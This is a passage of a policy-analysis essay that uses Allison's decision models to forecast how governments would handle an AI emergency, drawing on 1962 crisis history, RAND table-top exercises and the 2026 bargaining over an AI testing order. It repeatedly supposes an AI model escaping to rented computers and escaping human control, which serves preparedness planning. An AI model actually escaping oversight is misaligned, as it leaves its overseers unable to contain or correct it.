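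### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

A response cannot start until someone decides there is an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government could no longer control the threat through one company.

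Participants had no agreed threshold at which a wave of attacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also lacked a baseline assessment of which essential services were most exposed, so they could not decide which to protect first.

They could not reliably assess FlowGPT themselves, so they relied on what its developer chose to share. The developer had an obvious interest in making the risk look manageable. The government shared that interest because it had publicly supported and funded the company, and acting against it meant admitting a failure.

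These were short discussions of an invented case, and the same officials might move faster if hospitals were actually failing. But the gaps would exist in a real emergency too, because nobody can produce a tested threshold or an independent evaluation team in an afternoon. An analyst should expect the first cabinet meeting to be partly about whether the event is a crisis, and the first official risk assessment to rely heavily on the company's.

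### Proposals for preparedness and what governments have adopted

The main American proposals would add different capabilities to the list. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the government's own emergency system. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI company do not know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, and auditors inside the companies. They also propose a dedicated emergency unit, clearer responsibilities for each agency, and response plans with definite triggers and regular drills.

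Zelikow, Allison's coauthor on the 1999 edition, wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) with Cuéllar and colleagues. The paper puts more weight on what governments know and on cooperation between allies. It recommends that governments evaluate the most dangerous risks independently and develop countermeasures with the companies. It also suggests a playbook of options for when AI systems begin to improve themselves substantially. A 2025 framework from Somani and colleagues at RAND emphasizes, in Gruetzemacher's summary, organizational readiness and coordination among the many groups involved.

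For a Model II analyst, the drills matter most because they turn a plan into a routine. Independent evaluation comes next because it would reduce the dependence on developers seen in the European exercises.

Governments have adopted some of this. The June 2026 order provides for up to 30 days of voluntary classified testing before a model's wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. It also creates a clearinghouse where developers and operators of critical infrastructure can work on software flaws. Rules on reporting serious AI incidents took effect in California in January 2026 and in the European Union that August. New York's take effect in January 2027. Britain assessed 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which ones an AI emergency would require.

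Most of these measures help officials learn about a problem, but do less to settle who would contain an escaped model or check that it was gone. A forecaster should therefore expect governments to receive warnings earlier than they would have in 2024, but should not assume they can respond much faster.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

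The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. After the Americans briefed it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, but it too saw no immediate threat.

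The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued its first standards of this kind in 2024, was responding to separate results that Anthropic had published on November 30. On December 3, NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

A Model II analyst would have predicted most of this. The replacement standards existed, agencies were already promoting them, and the quickest response was to ask for faster adoption. Each agency did a version of its usual work. The NSA advised operators of sensitive networks, NIST reviewed standards, and the British agency assessed a threat.

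But Model I explains the main decision equally well. A rational government that learns its locks are weaker than it thought will install better ones sooner if they are available. If an analyst would have given that response a 90 percent chance under either model, seeing it happen is no reason to prefer one over the other. Model II is more useful for predicting which agency would do what.

The NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause cryptography research fits Model II less well. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies announced no pause in their statement, though they had restricted access to the findings. Model I easily accounts for the request, since the government would want to keep rivals from learning the methods.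 In the 1980s, some academics voluntarily sent the NSA their cryptography papers before publication, but that distant precedent is hardly a rehearsed procedure for dealing with an AI company.

The speed of the transition should be a better test. A Model II analyst would expect many networks to fall behind the faster schedule, because organizations have to find the old cryptography in their equipment, wait for suppliers and test the replacements. If most networks switch on time, that will count against the forecast. The case was unusually favorable for the government because it had a replacement ready before it needed one, whereas nobody has prepared anything comparable for a model running on computers that officials cannot locate.

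### Companies now hold the systems

In 1962 the American government owned the spy planes and warships and employed the people who interpreted the photographs. Kennedy's advisers might misjudge what the Air Force could do, but they could check by questioning other officials. In an AI crisis, private companies would hold the model, the computers and most of the expertise. Officials learned of the December findings because the companies that made them chose to share them.

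The analyst therefore has to include company routines in the inventory: who watches for an escaped model at night, who can shut it down, and when the company calls the government. These routines differ between companies and can change within months. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers have published different danger thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They add that the company safety policy Anthropic released in February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by Anthropic's rivals.

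McNamara could give Admiral Anderson an order, but a cabinet secretary who wants a cloud company to switch off thousands of computers has to find a legal power or persuade its executives. The company can suspend a customer under its own contract without waiting for a warrant. If a model escaped to rented computers, a company would probably take the first effective action, and the government's main contribution in the first few hours might be to phone the company and ask it to act.

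## Third step: work out who will be in the room and what each wants

Before anyone calls the cloud company, officials have to agree on what to ask for. To make a Model III forecast, an analyst lists the people likely to take part, what each stands to gain or lose, and what power each has. The analyst also identifies the action channel, because it affects who leads. If the government treats the escaped model as a crime, the attorney general will probably run the meeting and the FBI will want to preserve evidence. If officials see it mainly as a threat to banks, the Treasury will have a stronger claim to lead and will want the computers shut down. Finally, the analyst looks for a bargain that everyone with the power to block it could accept.

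### How ExComm reached its decisions

Kennedy chose ExComm's members himself. Most ran departments or agencies, but Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, came from private life, and Robert Kennedy's job as attorney general had little to do with missiles. Members argued without much regard to rank. They split up to write the cases for a blockade and an air strike, then criticized each other's papers. The president stayed away from some sessions so that members would speak freely.

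Much of this picture comes from memoirs, above all Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969), which presents him as an early opponent of a surprise attack. But the president's secret recordings show that on the first day Robert Kennedy also asked whether the United States could find or stage an incident that would justify invading Cuba.

The recordings also show how isolated the president was on October 27, when Khrushchev publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Most advisers opposed a trade, but Kennedy kept returning to the idea and argued that most people would think it fair. That evening he took about eight advisers into the Oval Office, where they agreed that his brother Robert would privately assure Dobrynin that the missiles would be removed. Vice President Lyndon Johnson and McCone, both members of ExComm, did not know about the deal. Robert recorded it in his diary,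 but Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had cut it while editing Robert's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*.

An analyst who counted the views of every ExComm member that afternoon would have predicted no trade. The analyst needed to count the views of the people Kennedy took into the Oval Office instead.

### Can the president simply overrule everyone?

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner argued that Allison had greatly underrated the president. He pointed out that presidents appoint and dismiss senior officials, as Bendor and Hammond later did too, and that presidents decide who has access to them. These officials' preferences therefore partly reflect the president's own. Kennedy also ruled out diplomacy and inaction at the start, and Krasner thought another president might have chosen differently. When ExComm decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base after the shootdown over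 Cuba, Kennedy overrode the decision.

Krasner also attacked the saying that officials' positions follow from their jobs. McNamara was more cautious than the generals who worked for him. Acheson had no department to defend, and Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were loyal to the president.

Some of Allison's evidence for infighting was weaker than it looked. Allison attributed much of the ten-day delay before the successful U-2 flight to the quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA. But the quarrel can account for only the first five days, because a flight on October 9 failed due to engine trouble and bad weather then delayed the next one.

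One reply, made by the political scientist Jerel Rosati in 1981 and summarized by E-International Relations, is that the president is only one of several chiefs and that others can reverse or ignore his decisions. Krasner's own account of the blockade gives this some support. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line from 800 miles to 500 miles from Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and the ships may not have moved promptly. Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about how agencies carry out decisions than about how leaders make them. He also accepted that agencies make policy when the president isn't paying attention, and that in a short crisis the president may have to take options he would otherwise have had time to change.

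For forecasting, Krasner has the better argument about the choice itself, so an analyst should find out whom the leader listens to before working out which agencies have a stake.

### A small group deciding about AI

*The Scramble*, a 2026 blog post about slowing the most advanced AI development, predicts that a group much like ExComm will make the main decisions. In its scenario, the president summons company heads and national security advisers to the White House, alarmed that AI systems far smarter than people could escape human control. The group has two to four weeks to reach a first agreement with the companies and with China. By comparison, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

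The first agreement would gain about three months by restricting the largest data centers. Officials would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors to check compliance, because they would have no time to learn to trust newer technical tools. The post argues that this could work because only a few data centers could train the models that matter. During those three months, the government would pay for better verification and negotiate a more lasting agreement. The post estimates that fewer than 100 people now work seriously on verifying limits on AI, and it urges them to prepare tools that officials could use on the first day.

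The prediction about tools is sound, since a Model II analyst would expect the same. Inspectors would have to do most of the monitoring, though, because satellites cannot show what the chips in a data center are doing. The prediction about the group depends on a president having already decided to act, which the post says does not look imminent.

A small group can keep a secret more easily, but it may lack technical knowledge. ExComm kept its secret for most of a week, so Kennedy could announce the missiles and his response together, before Khrushchev could prepare a reply. But nobody in the room could correct the Air Force's claim that the missiles were mobile, and civilian experts did so only after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

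Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that each member has a 3 percent chance of leaking during the week and a 10 percent chance of knowing the most important technical fact. A group of 15 has a 63 percent chance of keeping the secret (0.97¹⁵) and a 79 percent chance of including someone who knows the fact (1 − 0.9¹⁵). With 40 members, the chance of secrecy falls to 30 percent and the chance of knowing the fact rises to 99 percent. Adding one specialist who certainly knows the fact to the group of 15 sacrifices much less secrecy, lowering the chance only from 63 to 61 percent.

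That works if officials know which specialist to invite. In an AI crisis, many of the best candidates would work for the company whose model caused the trouble, and they might be reluctant to contradict their chief executive in front of the president. If Krasner is right that presidents appoint people who share their outlook, a group chosen in a hurry from close advisers will also contain few people who doubt the president's view of AI.

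### Positions that followed beliefs

RAND's exercises offer some evidence on how officials would divide. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a second scenario, which RAND ran six times in a similar format to Robot Insurgency. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

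Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, and were more willing to consider measures that could make a confrontation with China more likely. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

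The exercise is only weak evidence against the claim that officials' positions follow their office. Someone who plays a cabinet secretary for an afternoon has no department to defend, no budget to lose and no staff to face the next morning. Without those pressures, beliefs were bound to count for more. Girven, also of RAND, says the aim of the exercises is preparedness, not prediction.

The finding still matters because most departments have no settled position on AGI. A treasury secretary inherits a view on bank rescues but probably not on whether a one-month lead in AI would last. An analyst should record both what each player believes about the race with China and what the player's office stands to gain. When an official's beliefs conflict with the office's interests, the analyst should be less confident in the forecast for that person.

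### Washington's response to Mythos

The American response to Mythos, an AI model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a chance to try the method on real officials. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access because hackers could have used the model to find such flaws too. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

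Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon quarreled with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The table shows the main players in spring 2026.

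| Player | Stake | Power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury (Bessent) | Safety of banks and payment systems | Trusted by companies; had the ear of Susie Wiles, the chief of staff | Act quickly and sign an order on testing |
| National cyber director (Cairncross) | His office's lead on cybersecurity | A White House post, but few technical staff | Create a testing center under the director of national intelligence |
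| Commerce (Howard Lutnick) | Its own testing program | Agreements with AI companies; export controls | Keep testing civilian and voluntary |
| Intelligence agencies | Finding flaws in American and foreign networks | Secret expertise that companies lack | Test models before release |
| White House staff | The president's agenda and reputation | Access to Trump | Divided between security and minimal regulation |

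The office each player represented explains much of what they wanted. Commerce defended its program, and the Treasury worried about banks. The NSA kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis even though it belongs to the department that had banned Anthropic's products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Cairncross fits this pattern less well, because his office proposed giving a large new role to someone else.

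The table has no row for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks still co-chaired an advisory council on science and technology, but that role gave him no formal say over the order. He believed Chinese models would have similar hacking abilities within about six months, so he thought it was more urgent to strengthen American defenses than to review American models.

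### From a canceled signing to a task force

Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order on testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI favored it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In public, the administration contradicted itself. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared future reviews of AI models to the approval of new drugs, and Wiles and Sacks quickly played the remark down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* adds that Commerce's testing center publicized new agreements with AI companies and had to take the page down days later, though nobody told its staff why.

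The White House invited company leaders to a signing on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, while some were on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had called Trump that morning without other officials' knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios. Trump said publicly that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

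Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to a leaked draft from May. According to the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition once the draft's 90-day testing period was cut to 30 days.

The outcome makes sense if each side compared the order with having no order. Bessent wanted an order and would probably have accepted a weak one. Sacks preferred no order to a 90-day wait but would accept 30 days. Trump appears to have been content either way, so the terms moved toward what Sacks wanted. In a bargain like this, whoever minds failure least usually gets the better terms, and an analyst can often work out who that is in advance.

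The agencies divided the work among themselves. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for designing the tests. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Commerce and Cairncross only have to be consulted. The Treasury also leads the clearinghouse for software flaws. This puzzled Frazier and Rozenshtein because CISA or Commerce's standards institute would have been a more natural choice. They suggested Bessent's influence as a possible reason. That explains the choice better than expertise does, since the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little experience with AI more generally.

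Commerce had a consulting role, but ten days after the signing it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The controls put Lutnick, who had been out of favor, at the center of AI policy. The government lifted them about two weeks later without a public explanation. A forecaster should ask what other powers the losers of a bargain hold, because an official shut out of one action channel may act through another.

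In October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as a joint leader and lists the vice president, Bessent, the defense secretary and Sacks among the members. Neither article lists Lutnick or Cairncross. The task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities.

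The task force would be an obvious core for an ExComm on AI, since it already includes several of the people Trump would want. But it might only produce a report. Kennedy formed ExComm for one emergency and attended many of its meetings, so an analyst should watch whether Trump attends the task force's meetings and whether he consults it when something goes wrong.

### What an analyst could have forecast in April

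In April, an analyst with the table and a record of Trump's past decisions could have predicted that the Treasury would press for action and that Commerce and the intelligence agencies would compete over testing. A compulsory licensing system was unlikely, because Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI on his first day back in office. The most likely result was a voluntary program with duties split between agencies. The analyst could also have predicted that the NSA would find a way to keep using a model that could break into foreign networks, whatever the Pentagon thought of Anthropic.

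Much of the rest is clear only in hindsight. A list of offices would not have helped anyone predict Sacks's call on the morning of the signing or the figure of 30 days. Lutnick's return to influence depended on a warning from another company about Anthropic's safeguards. Clayton did not have his confirmation hearing until July, so nobody could have confidently predicted in April that he would lead a task force in October.

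People following the order closely also misjudged it in late May, when, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, it seemed dead for several days. A careful forecaster might still have given a weaker order at least even odds, because Trump had said the signing was postponed, Bessent's side still wanted the order, and Mythos was no less alarming. The Next Web raised the possibility of a weaker version. An analyst who treated the cancellation as final would have mistaken one move in the bargaining for its result.

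The evidence about motives is poor. Most of what is known about the quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross comes from anonymous officials and others close to the dispute, some of whom may have wanted to make a rival look slow or obstructive. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. The Next Web also reported that the canceled draft would have given Commerce's testing center a formal mandate. That is hard to reconcile with Pompilio's finding, because the signed order gives Commerce only a consulting role. The order's text, the canceled ceremony and Trump's public remarks are much more reliable. An analyst can use the anonymous accounts to suggest who might oppose whom, but should assign a lower probability to any forecast that depends on a single private conversation.

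### Company heads are now players

Company heads took part in the 2026 bargaining over Mythos at almost every stage, whereas no missile manufacturer sat on ExComm. Anthropic decided who could use the model. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, and Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he canceled the signing. In late September, Trump brought executives to the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

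Company executives belong on the analyst's list, but their stakes differ from those of officials. A chief executive may want the government to restrict a competitor, or may fear that a warning will give competitors an opening. The president also can't fire these executives, which weakens Krasner's argument. A president can threaten a company with export controls or the loss of contracts, but may hesitate if that company has the only people who understand the model.

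Rivalries also have more time to develop. ExComm's members had about a week to take sides over the missiles before Kennedy announced his decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fell out about two months before Mythos appeared, and the Pentagon then found it had banned a product its own cyber specialists badly wanted. If an Anthropic model escaped tomorrow, that quarrel would affect whom Hegseth believed in the first hour.

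An analyst can at least follow these quarrels through court filings, leaked drafts and resignations, but the list of players needs frequent revision. Sacks had left his White House post before Mythos appeared, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave by the end of June.
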